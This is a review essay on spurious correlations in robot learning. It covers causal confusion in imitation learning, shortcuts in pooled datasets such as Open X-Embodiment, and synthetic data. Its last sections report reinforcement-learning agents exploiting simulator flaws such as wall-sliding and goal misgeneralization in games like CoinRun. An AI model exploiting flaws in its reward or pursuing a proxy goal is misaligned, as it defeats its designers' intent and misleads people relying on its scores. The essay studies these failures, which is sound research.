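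Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, dispute how serious the problem is. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise in steps, much as flow matching does. Long histories did not hurt performance in a simple lifting task. In two harder tasks they hurt when demonstrations were scarce, but the harm shrank as demonstrations were added. On a marshmallow task adapted from *BPP*, a policy with a long unfiltered history often succeeded after training on 100 demonstrations, although differences between the robots may explain why this result differs from the one in *BPP*. They attribute some earlier failures to a poor choice of network, and note that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

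The two studies agree more than they seem to. Sobol Mark and colleagues also found that, with enough demonstrations of a mug task, the full-history policy caught up with their method. The copycat cue differs from a bowl that always stands beside a cup, because repeating the previous action fails whenever the action changes. More recordings contain more of these changes, which only the traffic light predicts. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copying among the risks of long histories, which seems fair while robot data remain limited.

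### What extra information can identify the cause

When more demonstrations would only repeat the same pattern, a remedy needs another kind of information. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, control how each demonstration starts. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record where the demonstrator looks. Dai and colleagues, whose cup-and-bowl example appeared earlier, ask the demonstrator to point out what matters.

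| Remedy | Extra information | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| De Haan and colleagues | expert answers, or trial runs with a reward | true causes found in tens of runs on Hopper |
| Wen and colleagues | knowing that the previous action is the false cue | Hopper reward up from 293 to 1,086 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | control of the starting state | close to covering the false cue by hand in one of two tasks |
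| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | eye tracking during demonstrations | scores 27.1% above cloning on average in 15 Atari games with a planted cue |
| Dai and colleagues | markers on objects and spoken descriptions | over 77% success, against about 40% for cloning |

The tasks are too different for these figures to rank the methods.

Pfrommer and colleagues test features at the first moment of a demonstration, before a shared past has linked almost every feature to every other. In the driving example, engineers would start each drive with the pedestrian at a random distance. The pedestrian's appearance and the driver's braking both vary with that distance, so the method keeps that feature. The brake light at the first moment doesn't vary with anything the engineers set, so the method hides it from the policy. They prove that the method never hides a feature the demonstrator uses, given enough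 demonstrations and some assumptions, including that the demonstrator isn't fooled by false cues. The method needs an encoder that separates the features cleanly, and they think imperfect separation explains the weaker result in their second task, a simulated two-joint arm.

Gaze training penalizes the network when its strongest image activations lie away from where the person looked. The robot doesn't need an eye tracker after training. This is only a partial remedy. In the game Demon Attack, showing the previous action on screen cut the cloned policy's score from 734 to 263, and gaze training raised it only to 437. In Road Runner, gaze training made no difference. In a driving simulator, it improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, since looking at the right object doesn't stop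 a policy from repeating its previous action. People also glance at irrelevant things. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that a weak penalty worked best in VLAs, and also reports gains on real robots.

CIVIL, a method from Dai and colleagues, needs more deliberate help from the teacher, who attaches small printed markers to the relevant objects and names them aloud. Software then blacks out the rest of each image. One encoder learns from these masked images, and a second learns to produce the same features from complete images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. When they also had to mark and name objects, they had time for an average of about 9 demonstrations instead of 11, but the resulting policy succeeded almost twice as often.

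Some of CIVIL's advantage may come from its training data rather than from removing false causes. In a simulated test, it almost always picked up a block from the middle of a table, where no demonstration had placed one, while every alternative succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position.

Pointing out the right features can't help if the robot has no access to them. For example, a driver may brake because of a horn that the car's cameras can't pick up. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) studies such hidden causes with a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze. The robot can't observe its orientation, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. A policy trained by ordinary imitation learns to rely on the compass and steers into walls when the wind changes direction. Policies trained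 with methods that account for the hidden cause ignore the compass and learn to navigate from position, joint angles and velocities.

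## How do large robot datasets build in spurious correlations?

Some false cues, such as a brake light or a repeated action, can mislead a policy within a single recording, but others appear only when someone combines recordings from different places. Suppose one lab always films from the left as a robot opens drawers, and another always films from the right as a robot lifts cups. The camera position predicts the task perfectly in the combined data, even though it gives no information about the task within either lab's data, where both stay the same.

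O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) built Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection that many general-purpose policies learn from, by pooling 60 existing datasets from 34 labs. It contains over a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot. They converted everything to one file format, chose one camera view per dataset and resized the images. They did not standardise the camera positions or the coordinate frames for the actions, so the same list of numbers can move two robots in different directions. A policy trained on the collection therefore benefits from recognising which dataset an image comes from, because that determines how its output will move the robot.

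O'Neill and colleagues found that policies trained on pooled data from several robots could outperform policies trained only on data from the robot under test. But *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that four robots supply over 85% of the real episodes in the pooled data, and that most of the datasets show a single robot in a fixed environment.

Xing and colleagues tested three general-purpose policies trained on OXE in SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates scenes from two OXE subsets, Bridge and RT-1. When given the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", which comes from Bridge, all three policies went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in RT-1.

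### Measuring variety and gaps

To find out how OXE could produce such mistakes, Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its subsets, a selection that the developers of several policies, including π0, have used for training. They took the first image of each episode, because later ones look much the same, and had two pretrained vision networks convert it into a list of numbers $x$, scaled to length 1. Their measure of a subset's diversity is

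$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}\big]},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from two randomly chosen images in the subset, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If every image is identical, $S=1$. With $t=20$, images that all lie a squared distance of 0.1 apart give $S=e^{2}\approx 7.4$. To measure the gaps between subsets, the same formula takes $x$ and $x'$ from different subsets.

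The robot subsets were far less diverse than standard image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower than these collections. Most subsets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in the collection occur in more than one subset.

Whether the robot subsets look closer together than the image collections depends on $t$. At low values, where even loosely similar images count, they do, because nearly all the robot subsets show indoor tabletops. At high values, where only near-duplicates count, the robot subsets look further apart than the image collections. The robot subsets therefore lie near one another but hardly overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

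Some subsets are fragmented internally, and the differences between fragments sometimes correlate with the task. In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but the tasks did not change with it, so the lighting doesn't predict the task. In a subset from Berkeley, people moving about the lab changed the background over time, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In a subset from Carnegie Mellon, each scene has its own tasks.

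### Why combining two subsets creates a correlation

A short calculation shows how the correlation arises even if each lab does nothing wrong. Let the task-relevant factor $u$ be the object's position and the irrelevant factor $v$ be the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues assume that a dataset consists of two equally large subsets, that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each, and that the subsets share no values of $u$ or $v$.

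Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A factor with $n$ equally likely values has an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits. Finding out $u$ in the combined data means finding out which subset the example comes from, which takes one bit, and then which position it has within that subset:

$$H(u)=\frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}+1 .$$

The subscripts refer to the two subsets, and the same formula holds for $v$. Now suppose that someone sees only the viewpoint. It reveals the subset, which provides one bit of information about the position. It provides nothing more, because position and viewpoint are independent within a subset. The mutual information is therefore $I(u,v)=1$ bit. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies to get a normalised value between 0 and 1:

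$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{2}{C/2+2}=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

with $C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$, the sum of the entropies within the subsets.

If each subset has one position and one viewpoint, all four entropies are zero, so $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$. The viewpoint determines the position, and a policy can fit every demonstration without looking for the object. If each subset instead has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and $\bar I=1/3$. The viewpoint now narrows the eight possible positions to four. A policy that relied on the viewpoint alone would choose the right position a quarter of the time, so training pushes it to look for the object as well.

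However, the mutual information before normalising is 1 bit in both examples. With more variety within the subsets, the viewpoint provides a smaller share of the information a policy needs, but it still rules out half the positions, however many there are. Removing the cue requires overlap between the subsets.

### How much overlap is enough?

For subsets that share some values, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound:

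$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+4-K}.$$

Here $K$ measures the overlap between the two subsets. It is the fraction of each subset's data that has values shared with the other subset, summed over both subsets and all factors, so it ranges from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared). The bound equals the earlier result at $K=0$ and falls to zero at $K=4$.

The proof assumes that shared values are equally common in both subsets, but the statement of the bound omits this condition. Suppose two labs use the same two object positions and the same two viewpoints. The first lab uses the left position 90% of the time and, independently, the left viewpoint 90% of the time, while the second uses each of them 10% of the time. The bound is zero because the labs share all their positions and viewpoints. But an image taken from the left viewpoint probably comes from the first lab, where the object is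 usually on the left, so the actual mutual information is about 0.32 bits. Adding a few recordings from the other lab's viewpoint would therefore not be enough to remove the cue.

In another respect, the bound is too pessimistic. If both labs use every viewpoint equally often, knowing the viewpoint doesn't help predict the lab, and the mutual information is zero even if the labs have no objects in common. Engineers can therefore remove the correlation by balancing the viewpoints, without changing the objects.

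Mutual information measures how well a cue predicts the task, not whether a policy will use it. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks favour whichever factor differs most between subsets, and they support this with an analysis of a linear model. Suppose the correct action is +1 in one subset and −1 in the other. The instruction enters the model as +1 or −1 and the viewpoint as +5 or −5, so either one is enough to predict the action. Starting from zero, training increases the viewpoint's weight five times as fast, and it ends with

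$$\text{action}=\tfrac{1}{26}\,(\text{instruction})+\tfrac{5}{26}\,(\text{viewpoint}).$$

The viewpoint contributes 25/26 of the output. If the model receives the first subset's instruction with the second subset's viewpoint, it outputs −24/26, close to the action for the wrong task. In OXE, instructions from different subsets are similar, since many ask a robot to pick something up and put it down, while the images differ much more. This may explain why the policies in SIMPLER followed the scene instead of the instruction, although a deep network can rescale its inputs in ways a linear model cannot.

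### Testing the theory

Xing and colleagues built pairs of subsets from LIBERO-Spatial, each with its own bowl positions and range of viewpoints. They removed the second bowl from every scene so that a policy could identify the target from the image alone. They trained each policy on both subsets, then tested it with the bowl positions of one and the viewpoints of the other. People watched every rollout and scored it 1 if the robot clearly performed the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it took no shortcut.

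Xing and colleagues tested π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and a diffusion policy that receives no instruction. Widening the range of viewpoints within each subset, or narrowing the gap between the two ranges, moved all three policies from complete reliance on the shortcut to some success. The shortcut score fell before success began to rise, so there was a stage at which a policy no longer relied on the shortcut but couldn't yet do the task. Adding bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, a difference Xing and colleagues attribute to the diffusion policy's lack of instructions.

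More variety was harmful in one experiment, which increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on the new combinations fell to zero. The formulas above suggest this happened because the viewpoint went from supplying 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task, with five tasks at each of two viewpoints, to supplying all 3.3.

They also tried two ways to repair the shortcut in the real-robot test described earlier, in which the viewpoint overrode the instruction. That test used 20 demonstrations with a tissue bag, all from one camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all from another. Both bags were on the table throughout. The first repair added what they call bridge data, which are demonstrations with a third object from both cameras. The second used an image generator to redraw each picture from the other camera's viewpoint.

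| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two subsets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Each swapped combination had ten trials, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 is about four rollouts. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, which may explain some of the gain.

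The bridge data worked without removing the correlation. If half of each subset's demonstrations show the third object, the mutual information between viewpoint and target falls from 1 bit to 0.5. When the target is a bag, the viewpoint still determines which one. But a policy that uses only the viewpoint now gets half the demonstrations wrong, because the viewpoint doesn't indicate whether to reach for a bag or the third object. To get those right, the policy has to use the instruction, and then it can also follow the instruction to the correct bag.

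Xing and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They showed that policies trained on OXE take shortcuts, but not which cues those policies rely on or which dominate. They measured the variety of images much better than the variety of task-relevant factors such as object positions. Their real-robot tests were small, and they did not test their repairs on a dataset as large as OXE. They also did not examine whether some network designs resist shortcuts better than others.

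### Same data, different shortcuts

Data can make a shortcut possible, but whether a policy takes it also depends on the network's design. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the LIBERO viewpoint test with more VLAs. With the two viewpoints far apart, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of rollouts with swapped viewpoints, π0.5 in all of them, and SmolVLA, a much smaller model, in none. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one from π0, it became highly prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with better benchmark scores, also produced a policy that often took the shortcut.

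SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but succeeded in only 10% of the swapped rollouts, compared with 62% when the viewpoints matched training. In most of its failures, it did neither the instructed task nor the one paired with the viewpoint in training.

Gerigk and colleagues also propose a training change called task scrubbing. It works much like Wen and colleagues' remedy for copycat policies, but it makes the task hard for a second network to guess from the image features. Scrubbing reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success with swapped viewpoints from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on familiar combinations. For π0.5, it worked in two of three training runs, and average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. After training, probes could still detect the task in the image features, so the method reduced the policies' use of the cue without removing it from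 the features.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Gerigk and colleagues chose how strongly to scrub each model partly by how well it did on the swapped combinations. An engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't tune the method that way. The method also needs a task label for every demonstration, and the researchers tested it only with pairs of tasks.

Their real-robot experiment supports the idea that larger visual differences create stronger shortcuts. A robot was instructed to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup always went left and a green one always went right. When the colours were swapped, a variant of SmolVLA followed the cup's colour in 17.5% of rollouts. When the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background, the same model followed the visual cues in every swapped rollout.

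Correlations can also arise between the parts of an instruction. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained six policies on data in which, for example, every star was blue and every cup was red. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. Neither object fits, so the robot's choice shows which word had more influence. They score the result as

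$$\frac{N_{\text{colour}}-N_{\text{object}}}{N_{\text{colour}}+N_{\text{object}}},$$

where each $N$ counts the rollouts that followed that factor. For π0.5 the score was 57%, meaning that colour won about 79% of the time. Colour beat object type in all six policies, and in most of them size and the verb had the least influence. A robot trained on such data might therefore recognise "blue" reliably and largely ignore whether the instruction is to push or to lift.

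### Collecting data that overlap

Recording every combination of factors is an impractical remedy because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Qi and colleagues used a simulation whose instructions have five parts with five or six options each, which makes 6,480 combinations. They use the available demonstrations to break the strongest links. If colour dominates object type, they record one type of object in every colour, then add a chain of combinations, each sharing a colour or an object with the next. In simulations that varied all five factors, this method matched or beat other sampling plans that used twice as many demonstrations. But it did worse than random sampling when π0.5 had to learn verbs and sizes, with 51% success against 68%.

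A similar chain works for camera positions. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) uses three cameras in each episode, then keeps two of their positions and changes the third for the next episode, so no episode is visually isolated from the rest.

Data from different robots is harder to connect, because a different gripper requires different movements. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) recorded two robots doing the same task with the same objects in the same places, then matched the recordings moment by moment. Replacing part of a large unpaired dataset with these pairs improved success on real robots by 22.5% on average, without changing the network or its training method. In their simulations, varied but unpaired data worked well for new viewpoints and backgrounds, but pairing helped much more with new grippers.

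Engineers can sometimes create overlap without recording new data. *CAST* (2025) uses a vision-language model to attach several instructions, each with suitable actions, to the same recorded observation, so the scene no longer determines the instruction. This roughly doubled the success of comparable VLAs in navigation and manipulation.

All these schemes rely on a policy being able to combine factors it has learned separately. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) found that policies can do this for some factors but not others, and recommends checking before planning data collection around it.

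### Synthetic images and their risks

Editing existing recordings costs less than making new ones. Xing and colleagues tried this with a robot that had learned to handle a banana in front of one background and a watermelon in front of another, with a different camera for each. Software cut the fruit out of each picture, filled in the gap and pasted in the other fruit. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but a similar edit in SIMPLER lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.68. The team did not measure how often policies trained on the edited data completed their tasks.

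Ji and colleagues edited 16 OXE datasets to replace the robot with up to nine others, producing more than 4.4 million episodes. A simulator moves each new robot so that its gripper follows the recorded path, and software pastes the robot into the original scene. They tested policies with two grippers on a robot arm that did not appear in the original recordings of the tasks. Training on the new data improved average success in these tests by 24% for a version of OpenVLA and by 45% for π0.

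The accuracy of the edit affects how well the policy performs. When Ji and colleagues had a diffusion model draw the new robots instead, the policies performed 27–30% worse. In some of the generated images, the gripper was in the wrong place or had an inconsistent shape. Such an image is still paired with the original recorded action, so the policy learns a movement that is wrong for what it sees. If a generator makes a particular error only with certain backgrounds or tasks, the policy can learn to use that error as a cue. Tong and colleagues warn that artifacts and physically implausible motion can introduce new spurious correlations.

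They studied how much synthetic video to mix with real recordings of a robot folding clothes. Their generator changes the lighting and background while following the outlines in the original video. Adding one or two synthetic videos for each real one cut π0's prediction error on videos with an unfamiliar look from about 7,000 (in their units) to about 100. On unseen videos with the original look, the error increased from 363 to 598 at the one-to-one ratio. On the videos with an unfamiliar look, the error rose above 2,200 with three synthetic videos per real one, then fell below 210 with four. They interpret the jump at three as a tipping point where the synthetic data overwhelm the real data. This is hard to accept because the error recovered at four, and a single bad training run would produce the same pattern.

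To choose a ratio before training, Tong and colleagues compute a score from the image features of each mixture and take the ratio with the highest score below the supposed tipping point. For folding clothes, this selected one synthetic video per real one. For a second task, picking up a toy, their published scores are highest with no synthetic data, so the rule, taken literally, would add none. Yet adding synthetic data raised π0's success rate on that task with a new background from 5% to 85%, over 20 trials. The evidence that synthetic data helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the rule for choosing how much to add.

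Other projects have found limits to adding synthetic data. In *RoboDream* (2026), gains levelled off at about 200 generated demonstrations added to 50 real ones. *LocoManiLab* (2026) trained GR00T N1.7 to control a humanoid robot and added variations on a few recorded demonstrations to the training data. This raised success on tasks that combine several skills from 56.2% to 68.8%, but slightly lowered success on single-skill tasks. Adding simulated demonstrations built from generated motions as well made the policy substantially worse, even though the simulated robot had carried out those motions successfully.

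## How do reward-trained agents exploit their training environments?

The last two sections described policies that picked up false cues from recordings made by people. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which researchers usually call an agent, has no demonstrator to copy, but it can earn its reward in ways nobody intended.

Reward-trained agents exploit their training environments for two reasons. The simulator may contain an error that lets an agent succeed by doing something a real robot can't do. Or the simulator may be accurate, but the intended goal always coincides with another goal in training, so an agent earns the same reward for pursuing either one.

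Most such training happens in simulation. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), learning a stable walking gait typically requires tens of millions of interactions, which would take a physical robot months of continuous running.

### Sliding along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues studied a navigation task in Habitat, a photorealistic simulator of indoor spaces. The agent starts in an unfamiliar place and receives the distance and direction of a target point. It can turn 30° left or right, move forward 25 cm, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the target.

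When an agent in Habitat hit a wall, it slid along it instead of stopping. Many game engines work this way because it makes characters easier for people to steer. Agents learned to push into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through an obstacle, so an agent's recorded path could be shorter than the shortest path physically possible. The real robot can't slide this way because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

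To test how well simulated scores predict real ones, the researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and scanned each layout into Habitat. They then ran nine agents on the same trips in the room and in its virtual copy, with 405 runs in each. The real runs took about 40 hours.

The nine agents combined three kinds of input with three training set-ups. The input was a colour image, a depth camera's reading, or depth estimated from a colour image. One set-up allowed sliding and made movements perfectly accurate. The other two prevented sliding and added moderate or full random error to the movements. Every agent trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings.

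The sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores:

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}} .$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s score in simulation, $r_i$ is its score on the robot, and the bars mark averages over the nine agents. A value near 1 means that an agent with a better simulated score tends to do better on the robot. A value near 0 means that simulated scores are little help in choosing between agents. Kadian and colleagues calculated the coefficient for the success rate and for path efficiency, which multiplies each success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken.

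| Simulator used for testing | SRCC for success | SRCC for path efficiency | Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 |

With sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Turning sliding off brought the simulated scores much closer to the real ones, without retraining. The match is probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine agents to pick the best of 22 combinations of settings.

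Their results don't support their claim that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 for path efficiency. The agents trained without sliding averaged 0.61 when trained with full movement error and 0.48 with moderate error. Because the agents trained with sliding had no movement error in training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding.

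Some of the inflated score did not come from a learned trick. In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning off sliding lowered path efficiency by 0.24 to 0.31 for agents trained with it, and by 0.09 to 0.25 for agents trained without it. Any agent that bumps into things does better in a simulator where collisions do little to hinder it.

### The same setting five years later

Most navigation researchers have since turned sliding off. But *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) found it still on in some published code, notably that of FGPrompt, a system that navigates to the place shown in a photograph. FGPrompt's published success rate nearly matched that of DEBiT, a larger system already trained to compare images. This had seemed to show that a small network could learn the task from reward alone.

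Monaci and colleagues retrained FGPrompt's design and DEBiT's under identical conditions. With sliding on, FGPrompt's design succeeded in 83.6% of attempts and DEBiT's in 90.5%. With sliding off, the success rate of FGPrompt's design fell to 31.7%, while DEBiT's fell only to 81.7%.

They then took the FGPrompt agent that had trained with sliding and tested it without. It succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, far more than the agent trained without sliding from the start, and further training without sliding raised this to 65.7%. They argue that an agent that keeps getting stuck rarely reaches the goal, so it gets little practice at comparing what it sees with the photograph. Training with sliding gave the agent that practice. However, most of the agent's failures came from running out of time while stuck far from the goal, probably because it had learned to slide. The same training had taught it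 a useful visual skill and a way of moving that works only in the simulator.

### Learned simulators and recent robots

Some recent VLAs practise in a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after each action. They can exploit its mistakes like any other simulator error. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the predicted video contains a successful grasp but the same attempt fails in reality. During training, success in the predicted videos could keep rising while success in the actual test environment lagged behind.

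One cause is that the policy changes during training and starts to take actions that are rare in the world model's training data. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues tested this by training the world model on 1,000 extra recordings of either the original policy or the improved one. Recordings of the original policy raised the VLA's average success on two LIBERO suites from 75.8% to 77.5%, while recordings of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. On a real Franka arm, their full method raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, so practice in an imperfect world model can still teach real skills. The gain depends heavily on the model's accuracy. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), success on LIBERO-Object improved by 0.8% with the least accurate world model and by 33.4% with the most accurate.

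A realistic-looking conventional simulator can do harm too. In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to fetch and carry objects, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

| Real success over 20 trials | Bottle into box | Bottle into floor basket | Basket onto table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% |
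| Then reinforcement learning in a world model fitted to real rollouts | 85% | 75% | 65% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy exploited visual differences between the simulator and the real room. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, since training can also simply damage a policy. The evidence would be stronger if the policy succeeded more often in the simulator but less often on the robot.

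In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot in learned simulators, then tested them in a separate physics simulator but not on a physical robot. The original researchers' learned simulator and some close copies of it produced policies that could walk, but every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. These failures may be due more to flaws in the learned simulators than to any trick the policies found. The released recording of the robot walking contains no falls, so a network trained on it has no examples for learning to predict them. Improving the predictions didn't reliably help. Singh adjusted 18 copies of the original simulator, and all of them predicted motion more accurately than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed.

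*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026) found that the physical quality of simulated objects directly affects how well manipulation policies perform. A badly modelled object can also make a task too easy. In a suitcase-closing task, badly chosen joint settings made the lid snap shut as soon as the simulation began, so an agent that did nothing would earn any reward given for a closed lid.

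Training in simulation can still produce policies that work on real robots. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a walking policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a real four-legged robot without further training. The policy followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller and recovered better from large disturbances.

An error in the reward can look much like an error in the physics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a robot had assembled a nut. The model kept reporting success too early, so the rewards rose during training but the robot never completed the task.

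### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, the agent gets all its training rewards by doing the intended task, but it learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In new settings, it competently pursues the goal it learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games.

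In CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Three other games gave similar results.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
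| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | target is a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

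In the last game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy there. In the maze with a line, neither choice is clearly wrong, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish competently pursuing the wrong goal from a plain loss of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. A competent agent with the wrong goal can reach states that a clumsy agent never would, including harmful ones. A perfect simulator wouldn't prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal, because the coin would still be at the end of every training level.

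Changing the training levels helped. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the levels, the agent missed it much less often in the tests. The shortcut in the maze was harder to remove. The researchers let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and critic in the same CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. The actor chooses actions, and the critic guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were high near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right,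 while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so anyone relying on the critic's estimates would have misidentified what the agent was pursuing.

### Does the behaviour show that the agent has a goal?

To say that an agent pursues the wrong goal, one has to be able to tell when it pursues any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

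The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed rule $d$ from observations to movements, averaged over possible rules. Both averages use weights $\eta$, which give the plausibility of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little reward in the new setting and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

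In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting place. But the researchers wrote these paths to illustrate each category, so the test shows only that the definition works on clear examples. The fixed rules used as alternative explanations were also weak, because they could respond only to the type of square directly ahead. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

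It makes more sense to describe agents as having goals in some of the games than in others. The rule "keep going right and jump over obstacles" describes the CoinRun agent as well as any goal does. In the mazes, the route to the corner is different each time, so the goal of reaching the corner predicts movements that a fixed sequence of turns could not. The same behaviour may still fit several goals. In CoinRun, moving right and reaching the wall described the agent's behaviour equally well before the researchers made the wall passable.

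An agent's behaviour can therefore justify attributing a goal to it as a compact way to predict what it will do within the range of settings tested. The behaviour doesn't show that the network represents that goal or searches for ways to achieve it, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate such a search.

### Randomised simulation and its gaps

The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator from one training episode to the next. It can change friction, masses, lighting, textures or the layout of a room. If $\theta$ stands for one setting of all these and $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in it, training maximises

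$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

where $\Lambda$ is the distribution from which the settings come. A trick that works at only one level of friction then earns little on average. The hope is that the real world falls somewhere within the range. For legged robots, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) lists motor behaviour, communication delays and ground contact among the main things that simulators get wrong, which makes them natural candidates for variation.

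Randomising a training environment doesn't stop agents from exploiting whatever stays the same in every version. Kadian and colleagues trained agents in 72 buildings, but the agents that could slide were able to do so in all of them. Langosco and colleagues generated 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end. The humanoid's simulator varied the objects' positions, the robot's starting place and the camera's tilt, but training there still made the robot worse.

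Exceptions that are too rare don't help much either, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, and training that stops that close to the best may never correct it. In their experiments, domain randomisation needed about 10% of levels to be such exceptions to correct the agent in two games, and 1% in a third.

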